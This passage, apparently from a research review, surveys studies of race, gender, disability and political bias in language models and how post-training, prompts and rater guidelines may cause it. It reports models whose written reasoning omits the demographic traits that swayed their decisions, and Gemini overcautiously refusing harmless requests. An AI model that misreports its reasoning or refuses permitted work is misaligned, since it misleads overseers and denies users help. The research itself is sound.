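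Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models across 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation they generated 100 candidates from public labour statistics and wrote eight versions of each résumé, one for every combination of man or woman, Black or white, and disabled or not. A block near the top of the résumé stated all three. Each model then picked one candidate from each of 70,800 pairs.

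Paired candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers estimated the effect of each group statistically. They fitted the odds of choosing candidate $i$ over candidate $j$ with

$$\log\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = \sum_d \beta_d\,(d_i - d_j) + \sum_q \delta_q\,(q_i - q_j),$$

plus a term for the order in which the résumés appeared. Here $d$ is 1 for a member of a group and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a qualification such as years of education. If a model ignores a group, its weight $\beta_d$ is 0.

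The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, or about 53 times in 100 such choices. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others favoured those without disabilities. Being a woman raised a candidate's chances about as much as an extra year of education, and somewhat more in better-paid occupations. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best models.

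### Compared with human employers

For a human benchmark, Wang and colleagues used a review of 169 experiments in which researchers had sent employers fictitious applications. Employers gave women 4% more positive responses than men, Black applicants 32% fewer than white applicants, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled applicants. Compared with these employers, the models favoured women more strongly, favoured Black candidates over white ones, and disadvantaged disabled candidates less.

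The contrast on race depends on which human study the models are compared with. In a large experiment with Fortune 500 firms, which Wang and colleagues also cite, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer responses. The human and model percentages also measure different things, because an employer can reply to both applicants or to neither, but the models had to pick one.

Someone who sees fairness as a remedy might welcome the lead that models give Black candidates because it helps offset continuing discrimination by employers. That argument is weaker for women, because employers in these experiments already slightly favoured women.

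### How much of the rise is general responsiveness

Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their base versions to see what post-training had added. The female advantage rose by 396%, the Black advantage by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models gave these attributes very little weight. In 100 choices between a man and a woman who were otherwise identical, the expected number of wins for the woman rose from 50.6 with the base models to 53.2 after post-training.

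Wang and colleagues conclude that post-training caused the increase, and the matched pairs support this. But post-training teaches a model many things, including how to follow the instructions in a hiring task. The weights on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%, from base models that had chosen almost at random. If post-training only made the choices more decisive, it would multiply every weight in the formula, including those for gender and race, even without a fairness rule.

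One way to allow for this is to divide each group's weight by the weight on a year of education.

| | Weight, base models | Weight, post-trained models | In years of education, base | In years of education, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black candidate | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled candidate | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Relative to education, the advantages for women and Black candidates barely changed, and the small increases could be chance. But this comparison shrinks the rise the most. Relative to grades or technology skills, both advantages grew by roughly half. If the weights on gender and race had grown only as much as those on qualifications, they would have risen by 57% to 89% of the actual increase, depending on the qualification.

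General responsiveness therefore explains much of the rise, but it doesn't make the gap harmless. A man rejected because of the gap loses the job whatever caused it, and a model can get better at reading résumés without giving more weight to a candidate's sex. The calculation mainly weakens the case that fairness training caused the fivefold rise in the female advantage during post-training.

### Why disability doesn't fit

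The penalty for disabled candidates grew after post-training, while some other disadvantaged groups gained. This suggests that the models did not learn to protect all disadvantaged groups uniformly. Wang and colleagues suspect uneven coverage in the training data, and they looked for it in Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully open training data.

AI judges, whose labels agreed with human ones at least 97% of the time, labelled 110,295 example conversations from the safety part of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Disability came up in 4.6% of the conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap widened in conversations about how people in a group are or should be treated, where disability appeared 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. In conversations that argued for a group's equal standing, disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less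 often than race.

This pattern fits the idea that models learn to favour the groups their examples defend most often. But the evidence covers only three groups in one model family. The data also defended racial equality slightly more often than gender equality, yet across the ten pairs post-training increased the female advantage more than the Black one. Nobody added examples about disability and retrained the model to see whether the penalty shrank. The safety conversations are also only about 5% of the fine-tuning data.

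The audit's larger limit as evidence about guidelines is that it covered example answers but not the instructions given to raters. Such a dataset could have come from a rule that names race and sex but omits disability, or from an even-handed rule applied to prompts that were mostly about race and sex.

The disability result is also less clear after accounting for changes in the models' general responsiveness. If post-training had multiplied the base models' disability penalty by the same factor as the weights on qualifications, the penalty would have been between −0.116 and −0.156, but it was −0.087. All three groups did better than this scaling predicts, so the models may have a mild habit of protecting all of them. The raw penalty is evidence against such a habit only if the weights would otherwise have stayed the same.

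### A second comparison, using names

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also compared ten base models with their post-trained versions, but most of their models came from other developers. They signalled a candidate's race and sex through first and last names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women, rather than stating them, and signalled age through graduation dates. Each model chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers measured how often it picked the one whose details they had varied.

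On average, post-training shifted choices towards Black candidates by 1.5 percentage points and towards women by 1.1. A few models produced most of these shifts. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised Black-sounding names by 7.1 and 6.5 points. After post-training, Gemma 3 penalised them by 0.2 points and Granite 4 favoured them by 1.0. Removing these penalties is an improvement under both views of fairness, and without these two models the average shift on race is close to zero. The outlier for gender was Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without it, the average shift towards women is 0.5 points, which is still statistically significant.

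The two studies find a similar advantage for women in the finished models but disagree about how much of it comes from post-training. Wang and colleagues' weights imply that, between evenly matched candidates, being a woman raises the chance of selection by about 3 percentage points after post-training, and Bone and colleagues found about the same. Wang and colleagues attribute about 2.5 of those points to post-training, while Bone and colleagues attribute 1.1 to it and find the rest in the base models.

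Older applicants did worse after post-training in eight of the ten pairs, by 3.6 points on average across all ten. Age is a protected characteristic in American employment law, so older applicants are a second group that should have benefited if post-training had taught the models to protect such groups in general.

Bone and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 through its training. The table shows how much each trait changed the chance of selection, in percentage points.

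| Version | Black-sounding name | Female name | Aged 45 to 58 instead of 22 to 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +2.0 | +2.6 | −5.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.4 | +2.6 | −10.1 |
| After DPO | −0.2 | +2.3 | −9.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | −0.1 | +2.4 | −9.3 |

The advantage for female candidates was there from the start and never grew. The advantage for Black candidates disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses example answers like those Wang and colleagues audited. If examples defending racial equality taught the model to favour Black candidates, that advantage should have risen at this stage.

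The difference in method may explain part of the conflict. A résumé that states "Black or African American" makes race far more obvious than a surname does, and could trigger behaviour learned in training that a name doesn't. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found some support for this in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. In six small models, the explicit label was the main cause of the differences they measured. Real résumés rarely carry such labels, so the results with names are probably a better guide to how these models would treat real applicants.

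### Gaps that survive an instruction against bias

Some of the largest gaps come from an experiment in which models were told not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the names. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

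The gaps were close to zero when the prompt contained little else. Then the researchers added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When they used Meta's details, Mistral Small's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed preferences of 6 to 9 points. Asking for written reasoning removed the gap in these commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

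Meta's text includes phrases praising diversity, which might have prompted the preference. Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases and reran the three commercial models, and the gaps stayed about the same size. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's group. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race or sex.

Every run included a warning against bias, so the experiment can't separate a trained preference from an overreaction to the warning. Results differed between the four warnings, with gaps of up to 15 points for some combinations of model, company and wording. The study also didn't include base models. It does show that a model can pass a bare swap test and fail a realistic one.

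Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched more widely for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. They had a language model read sample applications and propose features that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. It then wrote two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The researchers counted a feature as a hidden influence if decisions changed significantly more often in one direction and the tested model cited the feature in at most 30% of the changed cases.

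The tests covered hiring, loans and university admissions. Across six models, all 22 hidden gender effects favoured women and all 21 hidden effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In three repeated tests, presenting a candidate as female raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate by 0.2 to 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 to 2.2 points for adding basic Microsoft Office skills.

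The perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted different ways of signalling the same trait separately. Claude Sonnet 4 alone accounted for four of the gender effects in hiring. The 22 gender effects come from 12 combinations of model and task, and the other 21 effects come from ten combinations. The hiring task also reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés, so it partly repeats their study. Even so, all 12 gender combinations would be very unlikely to lean in one direction if models leaned either way at random.

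Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they say they have no direct evidence for this. Their hiring task used a single software engineering job, so a preference for women might have been specific to a field with few women. Wang and colleagues' data make that less likely, because the models they tested showed a preference for women that was no smaller in occupations where women are common.

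A seventh model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which Arcuschin and colleagues left out of their count, complicates the explanation. It discussed demographics openly far more often than the other six, writing in admissions, for example, that an applicant "adds diversity value". But it also had hidden preferences, of about 3 points for Black-sounding names in hiring and 2 points for women in loans. xAI had told its tutors to avoid raising racism unprompted and had marked down answers that distinguished between racism against white people and racism against minorities. If each company's own fairness guideline set the direction of these effects, Grok should have been the exception. It may have picked up the preferences from general text or other models' answers, or the tutors' rules may have affected how it talks about race but not how it sorts applicants.

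### Mixed and opposite results

Other audits found patterns that a general habit of favouring disadvantaged groups would not produce. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had several commonly used models score about 361,000 invented résumés. According to VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. A 2024 version of the paper, under the same title, estimated that with GPT, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than similar white men and white women 1.4 points more likely, while Black men were 1.4 points less likely. A rule that made models lenient towards Black candidates should have helped Black men too. The results fit a preference for women alongside an older prejudice against Black men.

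Wang and colleagues found no such exception. The effects of sex and race added up, so the models also favoured Black men over white men. They used newer models and résumés that stated race outright, and either difference could explain the different result.

In some audits, the direction of the effect changed from one résumé to the next. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. One version of Claude rated well-qualified candidates higher when they had Black, Hispanic or white names, and one version of Gemini rated an underqualified candidate lower with a name from any of the three groups. These effects come from having a name at all, so a study without nameless copies could miss them. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two audits of the same version of ChatGPT, one that found extensive gender and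 racial bias and one that found none.

The most striking opposite result comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), which tested models that rank résumés by how similar their text is to a job description. According to Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, white-associated names came out ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These figures count how often each group came out ahead, not by how much. The result is weak evidence about the effects of fairness guidelines, because these models don't write answers for raters to judge. It still matters to applicants, because an employer could use a ranking system to draw up the shortlist and a chat model to choose from it, and the two could favour different groups.

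Preferences in hiring may not extend to medicine either. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that models which look safe on standard tests still link racial minorities and poorer patients with labels such as "non-compliant". In one example, a model had to call one of two patients adherent and the other resistant, and it called John, who was white, adherent and Marcus, who was Black, resistant. These associations predicted discriminatory choices about triage and resource allocation. Claims about overcompensation therefore need to specify the task. There is good evidence that models lean towards women and minorities when choosing among applicants, but it doesn't show that they favour these groups in general.

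### Text added at run time

A preference can also come from the text in a trained model's prompt. To test this, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote two advertisements for each of 20 job titles, one welcoming under-represented applicants and one with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". The models then rated how well each job suited candidates who differed only in race. With the second kind of advertisement, Mistral 7B gave non-white candidates lower scores. The inclusive wording shifted scores the other way, far enough that the researchers call it overcorrection. The model's weights were identical in both conditions, so the change in direction came from the advertisement alone.

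That result doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, whose models kept their preference even without the diversity phrases. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's models were much smaller, and their advertisements differed far more sharply. Still, anyone who finds a preference in a deployed product needs to know what else was in the prompt before attributing the preference to training.

Google's image generator is the best-known case in which this is unclear. In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, and within three weeks had to switch the feature off. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. In Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, a senior vice president at Google apologised and explained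 what had happened. Google had wanted a request for football players, say, to produce people of more than one ethnicity, but its "tuning" for this didn't allow for requests where a range of people made no sense. Separately, the model had become far too cautious and refused harmless requests. The two faults "led the model to overcompensate in some cases", according to the passage quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*.

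Here the developer itself admitted that an effort to represent people fairly had gone too far, and there is no such admission in the hiring studies. The Black Vikings were a historical error, because the request already determined what the people should look like, whereas refusing to draw white people while drawing others is unequal treatment that a swap test would catch.

The explanation doesn't establish whether the fault came from training or from instructions added to users' requests. Michigan Public reported it as a "fine-tuning" error, which would mean that Google had trained the preference into the model. But developers also use "tuning" loosely for any adjustment to a product, including instructions that software adds to a user's request before the model sees it. A hidden instruction to show people of varied ethnicity could produce the same images of Vikings. If Google trained the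 preference in, the source might have been its raters' guidelines or its example images, and removing the preference would take more training. An added instruction could have been written without involving raters, and deleting it would stop the effect at once.

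## Side-taking on political questions

A hiring test can check that two identical candidates get the same result, but political questions rarely come in identical pairs. A Democratic and a Republican health plan differ in content, so a model may describe one more favourably because the evidence supports it or because the model leans towards that party. Whether the model counts as leaning therefore depends on what the tester accepts as equal treatment.

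### Paired prompts and questionnaires

The closest thing to a swap test is a pair of prompts that request the same help for opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health plan. The evaluator checks whether the two essays are equally detailed and well supported.

An older method gives models a political questionnaire designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

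Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave the Political Compass Test to ten models without requiring them to pick an option. Four models never picked one, and even the model that chose most often gave no choice for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 answers without a choice, 63 argued for both sides and 22 for one side. Most earlier studies had forced the models to choose, so they measured behaviour the models didn't show by default.

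Small changes in wording also changed the results. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements across ten near-identical versions of the question. When the researchers told it to state its opinion instead of asking how it perceived a statement, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 on a scale from −10 to 10. The largest such shifts were greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

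Yet GPT-3.5 and the other model that the study tested this way stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) objects to the phrase "spinning arrow" in that study's title because results leaned in a similar direction across retakes, models and tests. *POW* (2025) cites a study in which 23 of 24 models came out left of centre. Questionnaires therefore seem fairly consistent about which way models lean when forced to answer, but they are a poor guide to how strongly models lean.

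In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) suspects that forcing a choice creates the apparent leaning. Tam had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B freely continue 84 sentence openings. The base model took sides in both directions, writing that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model gave balanced summaries of both subjects. This is good evidence that post-training can make a model's open-ended answers more neutral, although Meta's post-training taught many things at once and Tam didn't isolate the effect of any rule about politics.

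The forced format can't be the whole explanation, though. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how popular models discuss contentious topics.

Two tests from the 2026 midterm elections show how much the format of a question still affects whether models take sides. The design studio Convovo asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked election questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

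A forced pick also hides how strong a preference is, since even a slight one can produce the same choice in every race. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This objection is fair when assessing the effect on voters, but a developer interface may be better for studying training because it usually leaves out instructions that a company adds in its own app.

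Personalisation can shift answers too. With ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Personalisation can explain this small shift without any rater guideline, so a test of training's effects should switch memory off.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations

For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

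- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean more bias. Among older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

OpenAI developed the grading instructions using reference answers that illustrated its Model Spec, so the test measures how well a model follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity. Someone who thinks the Model Spec itself favours one side would learn little from a low score.

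Emotionally charged liberal prompts raised the bias scores more than charged conservative ones did. The models may be more likely to echo angry liberals, or the liberal prompts might be more provocative, since the paired prompts aren't equivalent. In one pair, the liberal user complains of "racist border militarization" and dying children, while the conservative user asks why the military isn't defending a country that is "being invaded".

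OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 2% of answers concerned politics, for example, up to 0.5% of those could be biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed a month later and used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning that both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. The table also shows which models had a system prompt during the test.

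| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Claude's system prompt during the test told it to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 may therefore be partly due to that prompt. The scores also don't show which side got the better answers, so Llama 4's 66% isn't evidence that it leans left or right.

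A Claude model graded models from its own family, but other graders mostly agreed with it. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

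Later Claude models scored about the same. Tokenfeed reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Models have more room to improve on this separate measure. In the 2025 test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

### The neutrality traits in Claude's training

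Anthropic has also published some of the principles behind these results. Since early 2024 it has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". On subjects such as abortion and gun control, Claude should present different perspectives without taking a side.

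These traits work as a guideline because training rewards answers that match them. The rule about abortion and gun control is procedural, and the aim of being unidentifiable applies equally to both parties. That aim may lead a model to soften a factual answer that happens to help one party, so that it appears equally distant from both. Anthropic's list of intended behaviours guards against this by also requiring factual accuracy.

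The traits are the clearest published link between a political guideline and a model's training, but Anthropic reported no comparison with a model trained without them. The system prompt contains instructions for much the same behaviour, so we can't tell how much the traits and the prompt each contributed to the high scores.

### Leanings that arise without a fairness rule

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that a reward model can become left-leaning when its training data only separates true statements from false ones. A left-leaning model therefore does not necessarily reflect left-leaning guidelines.

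Researchers trained reward models of three sizes on each of four datasets: facts about people and places from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that models tend to answer falsely, and simple facts written by language models. They removed the few political examples before training. To test for a political leaning, they had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in a pair on the same topic. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

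The researchers checked whether phrasing shared by true and left-leaning statements could explain the leaning. A very simple model using only three-word sequences learned a similar leaning from the machine-written facts, but not from the other three datasets. Alternatively, the base models may have already learned to associate accuracy with left-leaning positions, for example on climate change. That explanation fits labour unions less well, since they produced one of the strongest left-leaning results but involve few scientific questions. On taxes and the death penalty, the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements.

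The cause remains uncertain. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing. Training the same models with the true and false labels swapped would have helped to show whether truthfulness was responsible. Nobody used these reward models to train an assistant. But the result makes a model's political leaning weaker evidence of a fairness rule. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and some of that leaning could come from raters rewarding accuracy. If so, a company's instructions on truthfulness might affect its model's politics more than its instructions on fairness.

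Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the source of models' political side-taking in their training data. They used language models to classify samples of the data for Olmo 3 and two older models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main body of text used to train Olmo 3's base model. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in its fine-tuning examples and 4.5 to 1 in its DPO data.

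The researchers then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same directions as the later versions. Across all the models, the average correlation between stances in the data and stances in the answers was 0.88.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base models' training datasets were very similar in their stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model's answers would therefore probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. The stronger evidence is that the leaning was already present before post-training, when no rater had judged any of the model's answers.

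Earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, as summarised by Fulay and colleagues, found instead that base models leaned further right and moved left after fine-tuning. Base models answer survey questions erratically, so neither measurement of their starting position is very reliable. On five of the eight issues, Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples took a significantly stronger stance than the earlier training text. Guidelines could have contributed to these lopsided examples, since the people and models that write such examples often follow one.

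### Political text and political answers

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that fine-tuning on political text changed models' political leanings no more than fine-tuning on neutral text did. If training data causes these leanings, political text should have the larger effect. They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, one full of political text and one without it for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. They then collected 2,693 completed questionnaires, using ten versions of the prompt.

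Fine-tuning on neutral data shifted the scores significantly in 26 of 32 cases, which covered four models, four tasks and two scales. Fine-tuning on political data did so in 24. The researchers point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, so they doubt that the test measures political bias in models at all.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained models on controlled mixtures of opinions, and the models shifted strongly towards whichever party dominated the data. The two experiments trained models on different tasks. Liu and colleagues wrote 25 versions of each survey question used in training and attached one party's answer to every example, so the model was trained to choose a side in the same format as the later test. A model trained to summarise political articles learns to shorten text, and the articles may take opposing sides.

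The measures differ as well. Kamal and colleagues counted significant shifts, so two datasets that pushed a model in opposite directions would have looked the same. The count also does not reflect the size of the shifts. For Gemma's social score on the classification task, the shift was barely detectable after neutral training but unmistakable after political training.

The two results together suggest that, for a fairness guideline, the number of political conversations in the data matters less than whether raters consistently prefer one side's answers. They also show that if a company rewrites its fairness rule, retrains its model and sees a new Political Compass score, it can't attribute the change to the rule, because retraining on almost anything might have changed the score.

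### Grok as a natural experiment

Grok looks like a good test of whether guidelines shape political leanings, because xAI's tutors learned from sample answers that differed sharply from OpenAI's. If rater guidelines mattered most, Grok should be to the right of other models.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. Grok was the exception, deviating clearly on migration, crime and gender. In Convovo's American test, Grok picked the Republican candidate in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

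Grok 4's score of 96% for even-handedness doesn't contradict this. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favor one when it has to choose. The tests also used different versions of Grok.

Grok's position is evidence that general web text is not the only source of models' political leanings. If developers train on broadly similar text and one model's leanings differ, its developer probably did something different. But xAI did several things differently, and the tutors' guideline is only one of them. The models also searched the web in Convovo's test. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and posts on X for 41%, so some of its choices may reflect those results. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns models that learn from users who have sorted themselves by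 party. That process could also separate Grok from its rivals without any guideline.

The events of July 2025 show how hard it is to separate these causes. In early July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. According to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), users soon noticed a shift to the right. In one answer, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. On 8 July it praised Hitler, and the next day xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4.

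The timing suggests that the system prompt was the main cause of the sudden shift. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI, blamed the new prompt and noted that such a change can alter behaviour without retraining. The instructions that tutors were studying by February can't explain a change that took a few days in July, unless xAI had also released a newly trained version. It may have done so, since Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" without specifying how.

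The tutors' guideline could still help explain Grok's political leaning before July, since Hansen said Grok had always been further right than other chatbots. But an instruction in an earlier system prompt not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media could have had the same effect.

The comparison is even harder after 9 July because the model had also changed. Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and Czopek found numerous falsehoods among the replies. A difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4 could therefore come from new data, a revised guideline, a new prompt or the broader change of model. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish its system prompts, so outsiders can test their effect by running one version of Grok with different prompts. To test the guideline's effect, they would need models trained under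 different versions of it.

### The federal order and disclosure

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, defines neutrality for companies that sell to federal agencies. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Anthropic's neutrality traits date from early 2024 and OpenAI's default of objectivity was in the first Model Spec that May, so the order can't have prompted either. It may have encouraged the companies to publish evidence of neutrality. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's evaluation in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI", but the tests don't establish either company's motive.

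The order required the White House budget office to let companies show compliance through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. The office issued its guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to write the neutrality principles into their contracts for language models. The order's list of documents does not include rater guidelines, so a company could disclose its system prompt and a high score for even-handedness while keeping its instructions to raters private.

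## How to trace a disposition back to a guideline

An investigator might suspect that a model is gentler with women who are late than with men who are late because the rater guidelines include a clause against answers that show disadvantaged groups in a bad light. The investigator works backwards through training, from the model's answers to the clause. Each step rules out some explanations, but only the last tests the clause's wording.

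| Step | What a positive result proves | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Run swap tests | The model treats the parties unequally | General text, any stage of post-training |
| Test versions saved during training | The habit appeared or grew at one stage | Anything the developer did at that stage |
| Search the preference pairs | The labels reward the habit | The guideline, the raters' own views, the choice of prompts and answers |
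| Test the reward model on altered answers | The reward model responds to the feature itself | The same causes, or the base model underneath |
| Look inside the model | Training moved the model in a direction linked to the habit | Any data that pushes the same way |
| Relabel under two guidelines and retrain | The wording can cause the habit | The released model may have acquired it another way |

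### Confirming the habit

The swap tests should run without a system prompt, memory or web search, since each of these can change answers without any training. In most disputes the model will probably reach the same verdict in both versions. Suppose the verdicts differ in 10% of disputes, with the model gentler to the woman in 6.5% and gentler to the man in 3.5%. Random variation also makes some verdicts differ, but it should favour the woman and the man equally often, so the evidence is the 3-point gap.

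If $\psi$ is the share of disputes with differing verdicts and $\delta$ is the gap, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the gap with

$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 870$$

disputes, each asked in both versions. If only 5% of verdicts differed, the same gap would take about 430. These have to be separate disputes. Asking 87 disputes ten times each would measure those 87 well and reveal much less about any others.

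### Finding the stage of training

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An investigator can run the same tests on each checkpoint to see when the habit appears. If the base model already has it, the guideline didn't create it, though it may have strengthened it. A habit that first appears during supervised fine-tuning probably comes from the example answers and the instructions their writers were given, while one that first appears during preference optimisation probably comes from the comparisons between answers.

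*Where do LLM values come from* applied this method to Olmo 3 7B, using 43,960 questions that each involve an implicit choice between two values. The researchers ranked 265 values at every checkpoint. The ranking changed most during the last round of supervised fine-tuning and during DPO, and hardly at all during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could verify. For most value changes in this model, an investigator could therefore check the reinforcement learning stage last.

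Base models are hard to test because they often fail to answer. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found that only 14.5% of replies from an early version of Olmo 3 passed as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% from the published model. When they started the early version's reasoning with the word "Okay", its behaviour moved closer to that of a fine-tuned version. A habit that seems new after fine-tuning may therefore have existed earlier but rarely shown up, because the model gave so few usable answers.

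### Recovering principles from the pairs

An investigator who already suspects a particular pattern can check the preference pairs for it by collecting the disputes and counting how often raters chose the soft answer for each sex. Two published tools look for patterns without a prior suspicion.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover a constitution from choices between pairs of answers. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice. The program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and asks a model which answer each principle favours in every pair. It drops principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to less than 10% of the data.

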